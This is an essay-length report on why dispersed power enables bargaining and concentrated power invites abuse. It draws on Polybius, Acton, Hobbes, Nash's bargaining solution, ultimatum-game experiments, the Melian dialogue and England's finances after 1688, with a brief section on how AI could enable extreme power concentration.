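# Why dispersed power makes bargaining possible, and why concentrated power tends to be abused

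## The two arguments and the terms they use

Political thinkers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether a community does better when one authority can settle everything or when several authorities have to agree. Two arguments favour spreading power. The bargaining argument is that people who can refuse, retaliate or leave win terms from others, while people who can do none of these depend on goodwill. The corruption argument is that people whose power nobody can check tend to abuse it.

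Writers often run the two together, because both lead to the same advice. They have different premises, though, and a reader can accept one and reject the other. The bargaining argument goes like this:

1. People offer terms to those who can withhold something they want or impose a cost they fear.
2. When power is dispersed, more people are in a position to do that.
3. So when power is dispersed, more people get terms, and fewer have to hope for kindness.

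And the corruption argument like this:

1. A person whom nobody can stop or punish pays little for using power at other people's expense.
2. Enough of the people in that position will use it that way.
3. So unchecked power tends to produce abuse.

"Corruption" here means any use of power for the holder's own ends at others' expense. Bribery is only one form of it.

The bargaining argument applies even when the person in power means well. An honest, kind woman might own the only factory in a valley and pay what she thinks is fair, while her workers care more about free Sundays than about wages. They can tell her so, but if she disagrees, they can do nothing more. A second factory nearby would improve their bargaining position even if her character stayed the same.

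The corruption argument does not depend on a deal either. A prisoner may have nothing to offer his warder in a deal, but an inspector who can dismiss the warder for cruelty still makes the prisoner safer.

### Power to block and power to act alone

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. This report uses a slightly wider definition, because some people can do enormous harm without anyone's obedience. Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes, including by getting others to do what they otherwise would not. For example, a caretaker who persuades the residents of a block of flats to move their bicycles out of the hallway has a little power.

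Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can make important decisions without anyone else's consent. For example, a landlord who owns all of the same building can decide alone to sell it. Power is dispersed when several independent parties must agree to such decisions, or at least not resist them, before they take effect. If ten residents own their flats and a sale of the building needs all ten signatures, power over the sale is dispersed. This holds only if the owners are independent, because if nine of them always obeyed the tenth, the tenth would control the sale.

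A resident who will not sign has the power to block, which is the ability to stop a decision by refusing consent, labour, money or obedience. A sale becomes harder as more residents hold this power. A resident who can leave the gas on has the power to act alone, which is the ability to cause a large effect without anyone's consent. Giving that power to more residents makes an explosion more likely. Most of the case for dispersed power supports spreading the power to block, and it does not generally justify giving more people dangerous capabilities.

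Leverage is what a party can withhold or impose, which gives others a reason to offer it terms. It is hard to classify because it can involve both of the two powers. For example, a resident who threatens to flood the flats below has leverage, and she also has the means to cause a disaster.

Mann separates distributive power, which people exercise over one another, from collective power, which they gain by cooperating. The total amount of power is therefore not fixed. Workers and employers fight over wages, but neither earns anything unless they cooperate.

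### Equality, democracy and decentralisation

Dispersed power does not require equality. The world today is grossly unequal, but nobody can decide for everyone. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and still describes power as substantially distributed, partly because no single company earns as much as 1 percent of world output.

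Democracy is also distinct from dispersed power. An elected president whom parliament and the judges obey holds concentrated power, at least until the next election. Lord Acton, the Victorian historian who wrote the corruption argument's most famous sentence, saw a danger in majorities as well as in the state. According to an essay on him in VQR, an American quarterly, he wanted law, independent churches and other self-governing bodies to limit both.

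Medieval Europe had the opposite combination, with a good deal of dispersed power and hardly any democracy. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, a summary of fellow sociologist Mann's work, Domhoff describes weak kings, a strong church, increasingly independent merchants, and lords who held down the peasantry with their own soldiers. The lords had leverage against the king, but the peasants had very little against the lords. The bargaining argument predicts this, since a veto protects the people who hold it but not the people they rule.

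Administrative decentralisation is easily confused with dispersed power. A king who sends governors to forty provinces has spread out the work, but he still controls the decisions if he can dismiss any governor at will. Mann distinguishes despotic from infrastructural power, which Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann, explains as power "over" society and power "through" it. Despotic power is a state's ability to act without consulting its people. Infrastructural power is its ability to reach into daily life and carry out its decisions. Europe's absolute monarchs had plenty of despotic power and little infrastructural power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both. Modern democracies have little despotic power, but their governments can reach almost every citizen. A state's ability to carry out decisions therefore doesn't determine whether one ruler makes them or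 many parties can veto them.

### Four sources of power in separate hands

Mann's best-known idea is that power comes from four kinds of organisation. Ideological power comes from bodies that supply meaning, norms and ritual, such as the medieval Catholic Church. Economic power comes from control over how people extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature provides. Military power is organised physical violence. A state exercises political power when it regulates a territory, which includes settling disputes.

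Most theorists treat armies as part of the state. In *An interview with Michael Mann*, Mann told Adereth that his involvement in the campaign for nuclear disarmament persuaded him to count military power separately. Domhoff gives historical reasons for the separation: the earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force on their territory, and some armies conquered without any state's direction. He adds that even an official army usually stands apart from other state institutions, which is why generals can stage coups. Schroeder calls the separation contentious. This report uses it because a government with formal command of its soldiers may not control them in practice.

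Mann offers the scheme as a way of explaining history. It yields advice on how to write a constitution only when we add that holders of one kind of power can convert it into another. A rich man can fund a politician, for example, and a general can depose one. Someone who quarrels with the government can still find an employer, a congregation and perhaps an officer who refuses to fire on them when different people hold the four sources, but not when one group holds them all. Mann reserves "ruling class" for an economic class that has monopolised the other sources to dominate a society organised around a state.

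Domhoff contrasts Europe, where merchants of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries enjoyed an autonomy that Mann calls unparalleled, with China, where states kept tight control of trade and religion. This comparison covers only two cases, both very broad. Domhoff grants that European life was no less brutal for most people, and Mann attributes Europe's later rise to "a series of giant coincidences". The contrast suggests that the separation of power was important for merchants, but it doesn't establish how that separation affected everyone else.

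### From Polybius to Acton

In the second century BCE, the Greek historian Polybius wrote *The Histories* (English edition of 1923) to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in under fifty-three years. He credited Rome's constitution. He thought every simple form of government has an inherent vice, as iron has rust and timber has woodworm. Kingship decays into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy, and democracy into mob rule, after which the people find a new master and the cycle starts again.

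Polybius blames the abuse of power on power combined with security, which is a narrower claim than that power corrupts. In his account, the founders of each government mostly behave well, and their descendants are the ones ruined. The early kings dressed and ate much like their subjects. Their heirs inherited safety and more food than they needed, gave way to their appetites, and expected nobody to refuse them. The same happened to the sons of the aristocrats, who had never known misfortune or civil equality, and to the grandchildren of democracy's founders, who had stopped valuing a freedom they had never had to win. The evidence is thin, since Polybius describes the cycle as a general pattern and names hardly any rulers.

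Polybius's remedy was to mix the forms of government. At Sparta the kings feared the commons, and the elders supported whichever side was weaker, so the state kept its balance "like a well-trimmed boat". *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change* (Lane, 2026) distinguishes this kind of mixing, in which the parts actively push one another back into place, from two others in Greek writing. Some writers meant a blend in which the ingredients can no longer be told apart. Aristotle mostly meant arrangements in which oligarchic and democratic elements sit side by side.

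Polybius also saw that dividing power forces people to cooperate. In the National Constitution Center's *The Histories, Book 6*, a Roman consul who marches out with his army looks like an absolute ruler, but he needs the support of the senate and the people to finish what he started. Each part of the state can "counteract or co-operate with the others", so the Roman system illustrates both the bargaining argument and the corruption argument. Montesquieu and James Madison later turned the idea into a design for separate offices with the means and the motive to resist one another.

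Acton's sentence comes from an argument by post with Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, after Acton had reviewed two volumes of Creighton's history of the papacy. *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* contains the letters they exchanged in April 1887 about how historians should judge the dead. Acton could not understand how Creighton could call the later medieval popes tolerant and enlightened, when popes from Innocent III onwards had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. He also rejected what he took to be Creighton's rule, that historians should judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton replied that any presumption runs against the holders of power and grows with their power, and then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

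In context, Acton's sentence is a rule about the burden of proof. His reason was that "historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." Since no court could try a pope or a king, historians had to judge them.

People who quote Acton's line often drop the word "tends", which matters because a tendency allows exceptions. One honest minister does not refute the claim, any more than one healthy old smoker refutes the claim that smoking tends to kill. Testing it requires comparing how often people with more power and people with less power do wrong. The half of the sentence about absolute power has no such qualification, so a single absolute ruler who governed decently would refute it. Acton did seem to mean the difference, because he went on to write of "the tendency or the certainty of corruption by authority".

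His evidence would not pass as a test today. He says he had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered the destruction of a clan. He picked these rulers because of their crimes, and he gives no comparison group.

Creighton conceded that he had let Pope Sixtus IV off too lightly, and that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of the mass of people. But he thought that a man acting for an institution is in a different position from a man acting for himself, and that the popes he wrote about were "sorely tempted by the possession of power" but also constrained by their office. The correspondence that made the corruption argument famous also contains the bargaining argument, which Creighton raised by asking whether tolerance is a virtue in the people who practise it, or only their recognition that no party is strong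 enough to crush the others. He suspected the latter, and he was not sure how certain freethinkers would treat him if they ever had a majority.

Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, pointed out that Acton's dictum could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn him. If power corrupts, some of the blame belongs to the power. His example was Napoleon, who had no law, police or fear of disapproval to hold him back. Butterfield argued that we cannot know we would have behaved better with the same freedom. This suggests another reading of Acton, in which power removes the restraints that keep most people respectable, without changing the people themselves. If Butterfield is right, choosing nicer rulers will help less than one would hope.

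### The case for one undivided authority

Jean Bodin, a French jurist, published his theory of sovereignty in 1576, during France's wars of religion. He held that every commonwealth needs one supreme, indivisible power. He argued that if prince, nobles and people all shared in making the law, nobody would be left to obey it.

Thomas Hobbes made the case more fully in *Leviathan* (1651), after the English Civil War. He wrote that the English would never have fallen into that war if most of them had not first come to believe that the sovereign's powers were divided between the king, Lords and Commons. He also argued that these powers depend on each other. An army is useless to a ruler who cannot raise money, and if a ruler gives up control of doctrine, preachers can frighten his subjects into rebellion. These are much the same sources of power that Mann later listed, and Hobbes wanted a single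 sovereign to hold all of them.

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of the book, he also used a regress argument against the opinion that the sovereign should be subject to the civil laws. He argued that whoever puts the laws above the sovereign must also put a judge above him with power to punish him, and that judge is then the real sovereign. The same reasoning requires another judge above that one, and so on without end.

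The regress argument works only if each check answers to a higher one. In Polybius's Rome, each part of the government answered to the others, and none was the final judge. Hobbes would have replied that without a final judge nobody can break a deadlock, so people settle it by fighting. The Roman Republic did end in civil war within a century of Polybius's death. But the English Civil War, Hobbes's own case, can support either side. Charles I had governed for eleven years without calling a parliament, so the war can be blamed on divided power or on the king's attempt to escape that division.

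Hobbes accepted that sovereigns commit abuses, but he thought those abuses a smaller evil than civil war. Lane explains that the Greeks valued a stable constitution for the same reason, since they feared *stasis*, the factional conflict that can tear a city apart. Both camps feared the same disaster but proposed opposite remedies, so much of the dispute is a factual question about which arrangement fails more often, and how badly.

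### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to concentrated power even if rulers never abused it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and he has good reason to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this condition domination and counts it as a loss of freedom in itself. In his view, you are free only if nobody can interfere with you as they please, however unlikely they are to do it.

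Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable the interference is. If the master will never interfere, they see little to complain about, and if he might, an ordinary account of freedom already covers the risk. Pettit's case seems strongest where dependence affects behaviour, as when people flatter the master and act cautiously because they dare not offend him. It also explains why someone might refuse rule by a benevolent despot even if the despot offered better terms than any negotiation would produce.

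### Why the arguments have returned

Both arguments have come back because of artificial intelligence. Rulers and employers have always needed large numbers of other people, and AI systems that do those people's work could end that need. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Leaders of projects that large have so far had to persuade a great many staff that the work is at least acceptable. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes from an online forum, divides today's checks into formal ones such as law and elections, hard ones such as the spread of money and armed force among rivals, and soft ones such as access to information. It adds that losing any of them makes the others easier to remove. The readers' comments underneath repeat the Victorian disagreement. One reader expects callousness from anyone with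 that much power over others. Another doubts that power changes people's values at all and blames flattering subordinates, who leave a ruler with a false picture of the world. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the most pressing problems, but accepts that competition between AI companies might keep power spread out without anyone's help.

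## How the ability to refuse wins a share of the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash gave the standard account of how much a person gains by being able to refuse. He imagined two people who can produce something valuable together if they agree on how to share it. If they don't agree, each gets a fallback, which economists call the disagreement point.

### Splitting the surplus

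Nash did not model the haggling. He listed four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet:

1. The two people waste nothing, so no other settlement would help one of them without hurting the other.
2. If their positions are identical, they get the same.
3. The units in which we measure each person's satisfaction make no difference.
4. If a settlement they would not have chosen becomes unavailable, they still choose the same one as before.

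Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The two people should pick the settlement with the largest product of their gains over their fallbacks. Call the two people Ana and Ben, write *u* for what each gets from the deal and *d* for each one's fallback, and the quantity to maximise is:

(*u*Ana − *d*Ana) × (*u*Ben − *d*Ben)

Suppose they are dividing 100 units of money, and each of them values every unit equally, which is what economists mean by linear utility. Their two gains then add up to a fixed amount, which is 100 minus both fallbacks. This amount is the surplus. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest if they are equal, so each person gets their fallback plus half the surplus:

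Ana's share = *d*Ana + (100 − *d*Ana − *d*Ben) / 2

| Ana's fallback | Ben's fallback | Surplus | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

When Ana's fallback is 100, she can get everything without Ben, so they have nothing to bargain over and anything he receives is a gift. When her fallback is 50, raising Ben's fallback from 0 to 30 increases his share from 25 to 40, although neither of them has become kinder or more deserving. Each extra unit of fallback adds half a unit to a person's share. Ana also gains half a unit for each unit Ben loses from his fallback, which is why threats can benefit her.

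The even split of the surplus depends on linear utility. Suppose instead that Ana's satisfaction grows with the square root of her money, so that the first few units matter to her far more than the last few, while Ben's utility stays linear. With fallbacks of zero, Nash's rule gives her about 33 units and Ben 67. She gets less because she is more afraid of ending up with nothing. A hungry person can therefore have less leverage than a comfortable one, even when both have the same fallback in money.

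### Threats to leave that nobody believes

A fallback can be what a person lives on while talks continue, such as a striker's savings, or what she would get by walking out for good, such as a job elsewhere. Economists call the second kind an outside option, and for a long time many of them used it as the disagreement point in Nash's formula.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that it is often a mistake to use an outside offer as the fallback in Nash's formula. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100, neither earns anything while they argue, and Ana could leave at any time for a deal worth 30. With 30 as her fallback, the formula gives her 65. But Ben can reason that she would get 50 by staying, so she would be foolish to leave for 30, and they split the money equally. If the outside offer were worth 60, she would leave rather than accept 50, so Ben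 would have to match it. She would then get 60, not the 80 given by the formula.

An outside option therefore makes no difference to the deal unless the person would take it. This result rests on a model of haggling that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which two people take turns making offers and every delay leaves both worse off. If they are equally patient and the delays are short, they split the gains almost equally. In this model a person gains by being able to wait, and a poor offer from somebody else doesn't help her wait. Binmore and colleagues ran an experiment in which this prediction about outside options did well against the conventional one.

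In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied players' outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would suddenly end, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, players with one seemed to expect this, and the pairs often wasted money. Behaviour still tended to shift in the predicted direction. The theory therefore seems more reliable about who gains from a change in position than about how much they gain.

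In the valley with one factory, then, a second factory would improve the workers' bargaining position if it offered jobs they would actually take. If it paid much less than they already earn, it might only stop their employer from cutting wages to that level. A strike fund could help them more, because it would give them money to live on during a dispute.

### How two votes can be worth a third of the power

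With three or more parties, leverage also depends on who can do without whom, and the size of a party's holdings can be a poor guide to its leverage. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of power in voting bodies. If voters join a coalition one at a time, one of them turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's power is the share of all possible joining orders in which he or she is that pivotal voter.

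In a company whose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes and decide by majority, no shareholder can win a vote alone, but any two can win together. If they join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always completes the majority. Each shareholder is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power, including the one with 2 percent. If one of the larger shareholders then transfers two percentage points to the other, the holdings become 51, 47 and 2. The largest shareholder can now win every vote alone, so she has all the power and the other two have none, even though one of them holds 47 percent.

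The decision rule matters as much as the holdings. If the company with the 51, 47 and 2 split required a two-thirds majority, the two large shareholders would need each other and would each have half the power, while the small one would still have none. If it required unanimity, each of the three would have a third. Luxembourg was similarly powerless over Commission proposals in the early European Economic Community. It had one of the 17 votes in the Council, and these proposals needed 12 to pass. The other members all had even numbers of votes, so they could never reach exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never decide the result.

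The index treats every order as equally likely, although the two big shareholders may be close or may dislike each other. It measures the power that the voting rules give people before anyone knows their opinions. Still, it explains why dispersed power does not require equality. Someone with nearly half the votes can have no leverage, while someone with very few can have real leverage if the others are divided and each of them needs a partner.

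### Games with and without a veto

Economists have tested how much a veto is worth by comparing two games. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives two strangers a sum of money, and one of them, the proposer, suggests how to divide it. The other, the responder, can accept that split or refuse it, but if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the person with the money divides it and the recipient has no say, so the main difference between the games is the responder's power to refuse.

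A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, because a little is better than nothing. A selfish proposer who knew this would offer the smallest possible amount. The responder's threat to use the veto would then be a bluff, like Ana's threat to leave for 30, and would win the responder almost nothing.

Real responders refuse some offers, though. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, describe the earliest experiment, which Güth and colleagues published in 1982. Proposers offered 36.7 percent of the money on average, and one responder gave up 1.20 German marks rather than let the proposer keep 2.80. Oosterbeek and colleagues also pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 percent, and the average rejection rate was 16.2 percent. Responders rejected less often when the offer was a larger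 share of the money or when there was more money to divide.

The sums were mostly small, with a median of $10, and most of the results came from students of economics or business. But higher stakes changed the offers little. The offered share fell by less than 6 percentage points from the smallest sum to the largest, which was worth about two months of average income in the country concerned.

Dictators give less, but most give something. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined more than a hundred experiments, in which 64 percent of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3 percent of the money.

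Comparing averages from different laboratories is risky, so the best evidence comes from studies that ran both games in the same way. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues did this with and without real payment in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994). When they paid people, the results of the two games differed significantly, even when they doubled the money. They concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers. According to *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998), 79 percent of the dictators who had $10 to divide in the 1994 study gave something, 20 percent gave half, and the most common gift was $3. The average gift was roughly a fifth of the money.

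### How much of the offer is fear

If we subtract Engel's average dictator-game gift from the average ultimatum offer, the veto is worth about 12 percentage points, and generosity accounts for most of what a responder gets. If we instead use the gifts in the study by Forsythe and colleagues, the veto accounts for about half. Both estimates are unreliable because gifts in the dictator game depend heavily on how the experimenter sets it up.

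Hoffman and colleagues (1994) suspected dictators were generous because the experimenter could see them. They gave each dictator an envelope of banknotes and blank slips of paper, so that nobody could work out who had given what. About two-thirds of the dictators then gave nothing, and fewer than 6 percent gave half. Bolton and colleagues later directly tested the effect of being observed and found none. They thought differences in the written instructions explained why the studies' results differed. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found that giving also falls when dictators can take money from recipients as well as give it. They found the analysis otherwise robust. When Bohnet and Frey let dictators see the recipients and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to 52 percent.

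A recipient with no veto can expect anything from almost nothing to half, depending on wording, privacy and whether the dictator can see a face, none of which the recipient controls. Ultimatum offers also vary, and single studies have reported averages as low as 26 percent, in Peru, and as high as 51 percent, in Japan, but the responder can at least punish a low offer by rejecting it.

An experiment by Bolton and Zwick (1995) isolates the effect of that punishment. Proposers had $4 and chose between an equal split and one that favoured themselves. In the ultimatum version, a refusal left both players with nothing. In the other version, called the impunity game, refusing an unequal split cost only the responder money. Over the last five rounds of the ultimatum version, proposers chose the unequal split and responders accepted it in 30 percent of games. Hiding the players' choices from the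 experimenter raised this to 46 percent. In the impunity game it was 100 percent, so the ability to refuse never won responders an equal split when refusing cost the proposer nothing.

Some generosity remained. The unequal splits left the responder between $0.20 and $1.80, and a proposer who chose them in all five rounds gave away $5 out of $20. That 25 percent is close to what dictators usually give. Bolton and colleagues found that dictators decide how much to give based on the total money available in the session, which would explain why nobody saw a reason to give more.

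The balance between fear and fairness also varies between societies. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results, found that the difference between the two games is harder to detect in less developed countries. *Fairness Without Punishment*, by Henrich and Henrich, describes two Fijian villages where most people accepted an offer of zero, so fear of refusal can hardly have been a strong motive there. Elsewhere, fear of refusal alone might be enough to motivate a generous offer. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter in CORE Econ's economics textbook, discusses a group of farmers of whom 89 percent accepted an offer of 40 percent of the money and far fewer accepted less. A completely selfish proposer in that group could expect to keep about 53 percent by offering 40. Offering 30 would earn him more only if more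 than three-quarters of responders accepted.

In the ultimatum game, a sense of fairness makes some proposers generous and makes responders angry enough to reject low offers, even though they lose money by doing so. The risk of rejection gives selfish proposers a reason to make generous offers too. A responder who cared only about money would have no leverage, because they would accept any offer above zero.

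### Melos

In 416 BCE Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that had refused to join its empire. Thucydides, in the fifth book of his history of the Peloponnesian War, presents the negotiation as a dialogue. The Athenian envoys decline to discuss justice, which they think matters only between equals in power. Otherwise, in Crawley's translation, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must." They demand submission and tribute. The Melians offer friendship and neutrality, and hope for help from the gods and Sparta, but Sparta sends none. After a siege the Melians surrender, and the Athenians kill the men, enslave the women and children, and settle the island.

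The Melians had a little leverage, although people usually read their story as one of having none. A siege costs money and a ruined island pays no tribute, and the Athenian envoys admit that Athens would profit by not destroying them. In return for submission, the Melians could have kept their land. Suppose the island was worth 100 to Athens and a siege would cost 10. Without a deal, Athens would get 90 and Melos would get nothing, so Nash's formula gives Athens 95 and Melos 5. That looks roughly like the offer the Melians got, assuming that Athens would have kept its word.

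The formula does not explain why the Melians turned the offer down. Nash assumed that both sides know what will happen if they fail to agree, but the Melians overestimated their chances. They may also have thought that no amount of safety could make up for losing their freedom. The Athenians had their own reason to be rigid, telling the Melians that Athens's subjects would take friendship with a weak island as a sign of weakness. A ruler with many subjects may refuse even a tiny concession, because all of them might ask for the same.

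The Melians also warned that Athens might one day need mercy, and in 404 BCE it did. Xenophon writes that when the Athenians heard they had lost their last fleet, they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but the Spartans refused, citing Athens' service against Persia. Some historians suspect that Sparta also wanted a counterweight to Thebes. Either way, the Athenians had almost nothing left to bargain with, and they survived because a stronger party chose to spare them.

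This is weak evidence about how negotiations usually go. Thucydides was in exile at the time, and he says he made the speakers in his history say what he thought each situation called for. Still, the killing is well attested, and it is hard to believe the Athenians would have done the same to an island with a hundred warships.

### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume imagines an extreme case in the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where rational creatures live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would own things only as long as we let them. In his theory, people invent the rules of property because the rules are useful to everyone who keeps them, and we would gain nothing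 by keeping them with creatures who couldn't retaliate.

Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals. He says Europeans felt so superior to "Indians" that they imagined the same relation there, and threw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. This example weakens his hope that the strong would treat the weak gently. He also discusses women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. Hume thought that men were strong enough to maintain this tyranny as long as they stayed united, but that women could usually charm some of them into breaking with the rest. The tone is of its time, but the example fits the bargaining argument because it shows weak people gaining leverage when the strong are divided.

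As a theory of what we owe one another, this has the ugly consequence of excluding babies and severely disabled people, who can't retaliate either. David Gauthier, who built a moral theory on bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), accepted that exclusion. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), treated it as a reason to reject theories that base justice on mutual advantage. I think Nussbaum is right about the morality, but her objection doesn't refute the bargaining argument as an explanation of how people behave, so we can still expect that the weak often won't get the justice they deserve.

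Even as an explanation, it has exceptions. Most parents love their babies, who have nothing to offer in a negotiation. When parents don't, courts can step in, and the babies then rely on somebody else's power. Animals are closer to Hume's case. Many countries have laws against cruelty to them, so compassion clearly has some effect, yet farmers slaughter tens of billions of land animals every year. Gentle treatment tends to stop when it becomes expensive. Dictators in laboratory games behave similarly, giving away some of the money and keeping most of it.

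### The same leverage permits extortion

Nash's formula treats withholding help and threatening harm the same way. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben had 100 units to divide and fallbacks of zero, so each got 50. If Ana can burn down Ben's shop without losing anything herself, and he would lose 40, his fallback drops to −40. The surplus grows to 140, and the formula gives Ana 70 and Ben 30 without her having to carry out the threat. If she would lose 10 from the fire, she would still get 65. A threat increases the share of the person making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the victim more than the threatener. Nash saw this, and in a second paper, published in 1953, he had both sides choose their threats before they bargain.

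A useful way to tell bargaining from extortion is to ask whether one person would leave the other worse off than if they had never met. A worker on strike withholds her labour, which leaves her employer where he would have been if she had never taken the job. Ana would leave Ben worse off. The test doesn't catch every abuse, because a man who owns the only well in a desert also merely withholds something, yet he can charge a thirsty traveller everything she has.

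Results from the ultimatum game suggest that Ben should be careful about assuming Ana is bluffing, even if the fire would harm her too. Responders give up money to punish people they are angry with, and a temper makes a blackmailer's threat believable in the same way that it makes a poor responder's refusal believable.

Vetoes can also lead to something close to extortion without any threat of violence. Suppose the ten flat owners, who can sell their building only if they all sign, would gain a total of 100 from the sale. If they bargain as ten equals, each gets 10. If nine sign early and then negotiate as a single party with the tenth, Nash's formula gives him 50, and the others get less than 6 each.

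## Why a ruler nobody can punish cannot make a believable promise

Nash worked out how two people would divide the gains from a deal, assuming that both would keep to it. Most people who sign a contract can assume the same, because a court will make the other side pay for breaking it. Nobody can do this to a ruler who controls the courts, and that often stops him from getting a deal. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party will later be able to gain by breaking it.

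### A loan nobody will make

Suppose a king wants to borrow 100 for a project that will return 130. He promises to repay 110, which would leave him with 20 and his lender with a profit of 10. But once the project has paid off, he can default and keep all 130. If nobody can punish him, he gains by defaulting, so the lender has reason to doubt his promise. If a parliament can impose a loss of 120 on him for defaulting, perhaps by refusing him taxes, default leaves him with only 10. He then does better by repaying, and the lender has reason to believe him.

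| What happens | King gets, no penalty | King gets, penalty of 120 | Lender gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| He borrows and repays | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| He borrows and defaults | 130 | 10 | −100 |
| Nobody lends to him | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A king who cannot be punished gets 130 if he defaults and 20 if he repays, so he would default. The lender can see this in advance, so she keeps her money and he gets nothing. If parliament can impose a penalty that leaves him with only 10 after a default, he would rather repay, so she lends. The king whom parliament can punish is therefore better off by 20, and parliament never has to punish him. A penalty of 100 would be too small, because defaulting would still leave him with 30, more than the 20 he gets by repaying, so he would get no loan.

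Even an honest king can't borrow unless lenders can tell him from a dishonest one. And if they can, he may still die before the debt is due, leaving his son to decide whether to repay it.

The ruler's wish to borrow again might make his promise to repay believable. Suppose he can have the same loan every year as long as he repays, and nobody will lend to him after a default. Repaying then earns him 20 a year indefinitely, while defaulting earns him 130 once. If he values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, the yearly 20s are worth 200 to him now, which is more than 130, so he repays. If he fears losing his throne in a war and values each year's income at only half of the previous year's, they are worth 40 and he defaults. His reputation therefore restrains him least in wartime, when he most needs money.

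### England before and after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, used this reasoning to explain how England came to borrow heavily after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. They thought reputation often kept kings honest but failed in expensive wars. It also failed when a king could borrow from someone else, because his old lenders then lost what leverage they had. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants, who could lend to him instead, had begun to operate on a larger scale.

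The Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, often broke their word. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London at 10 percent for one year. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal, and forced the lenders to renew the loan year after year. They got their money back in 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 the government of his son, Charles I, seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. The victims could not expect much help from the judges, since the Stuarts dismissed chief justices who ruled against them.

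After 1688 a king could do much less alone. Parliament controlled new taxes, had to consent to any change in the terms of the king's loans, and soon won the right to audit the Crown's spending. Judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament acted to remove them. Opponents of the Crown had removed two kings in forty years, so the threat to remove a third was easy to believe. William had reason to accept these limits because Parliament gave him enough revenue to fight France.

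The lenders to a large loan of 1694 formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loan accounts. It would have had to stop its own payments if the Crown stopped paying interest, so a default would have wrecked the bank that the government borrowed through. North and Weingast give these figures for the debt and for the rates on selected long-term loans:

| Year | Government debt | Interest rate |
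|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | 6 to 30 percent, for small short-term loans |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3 percent |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5 percent (loan of 1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3 percent (loan of 1731) |

In the first nine years the debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent. The fall in interest rates is harder to interpret, because the rate depended on the terms of each loan as well as on trust in the government. The first long-term loan, in 1693, cost 14 percent. Two loans became law in March 1694, and one cost 14 percent while the other cost 8.

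Parliament could in principle have behaved as badly as the Stuarts, but North and Weingast thought several obstacles prevented this. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could grant it, the courts were independent, and nobody had rebuilt the royal machinery for interfering in trade, which Parliament had destroyed in the 1640s.

### What the critics found

North and Weingast also claimed that private property became safer after 1688. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this claim, as Cox (2016) explains in *Property Rights*. People who fear confiscation demand a higher return on what they own, so returns should have fallen if property became safer. Clark collected the returns on land, houses, tithes and private bonds that charities held between 1540 and 1837, and found no such fall. He concluded that for most private investors "nothing special happened in 1688".

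Insecurity does show up in asset prices elsewhere. Clark's later chapter *Institutions* includes a district near Ghent where land lost more than four-fifths of its value between the 1550s and the 1580s, as armies fought over Dutch independence. Hodgson, in *1688 and All That*, also thinks that English property was relatively secure from the thirteenth century. Cox largely agrees, but he sees 1688 as a turning point for rights to trade abroad and rights to develop land.

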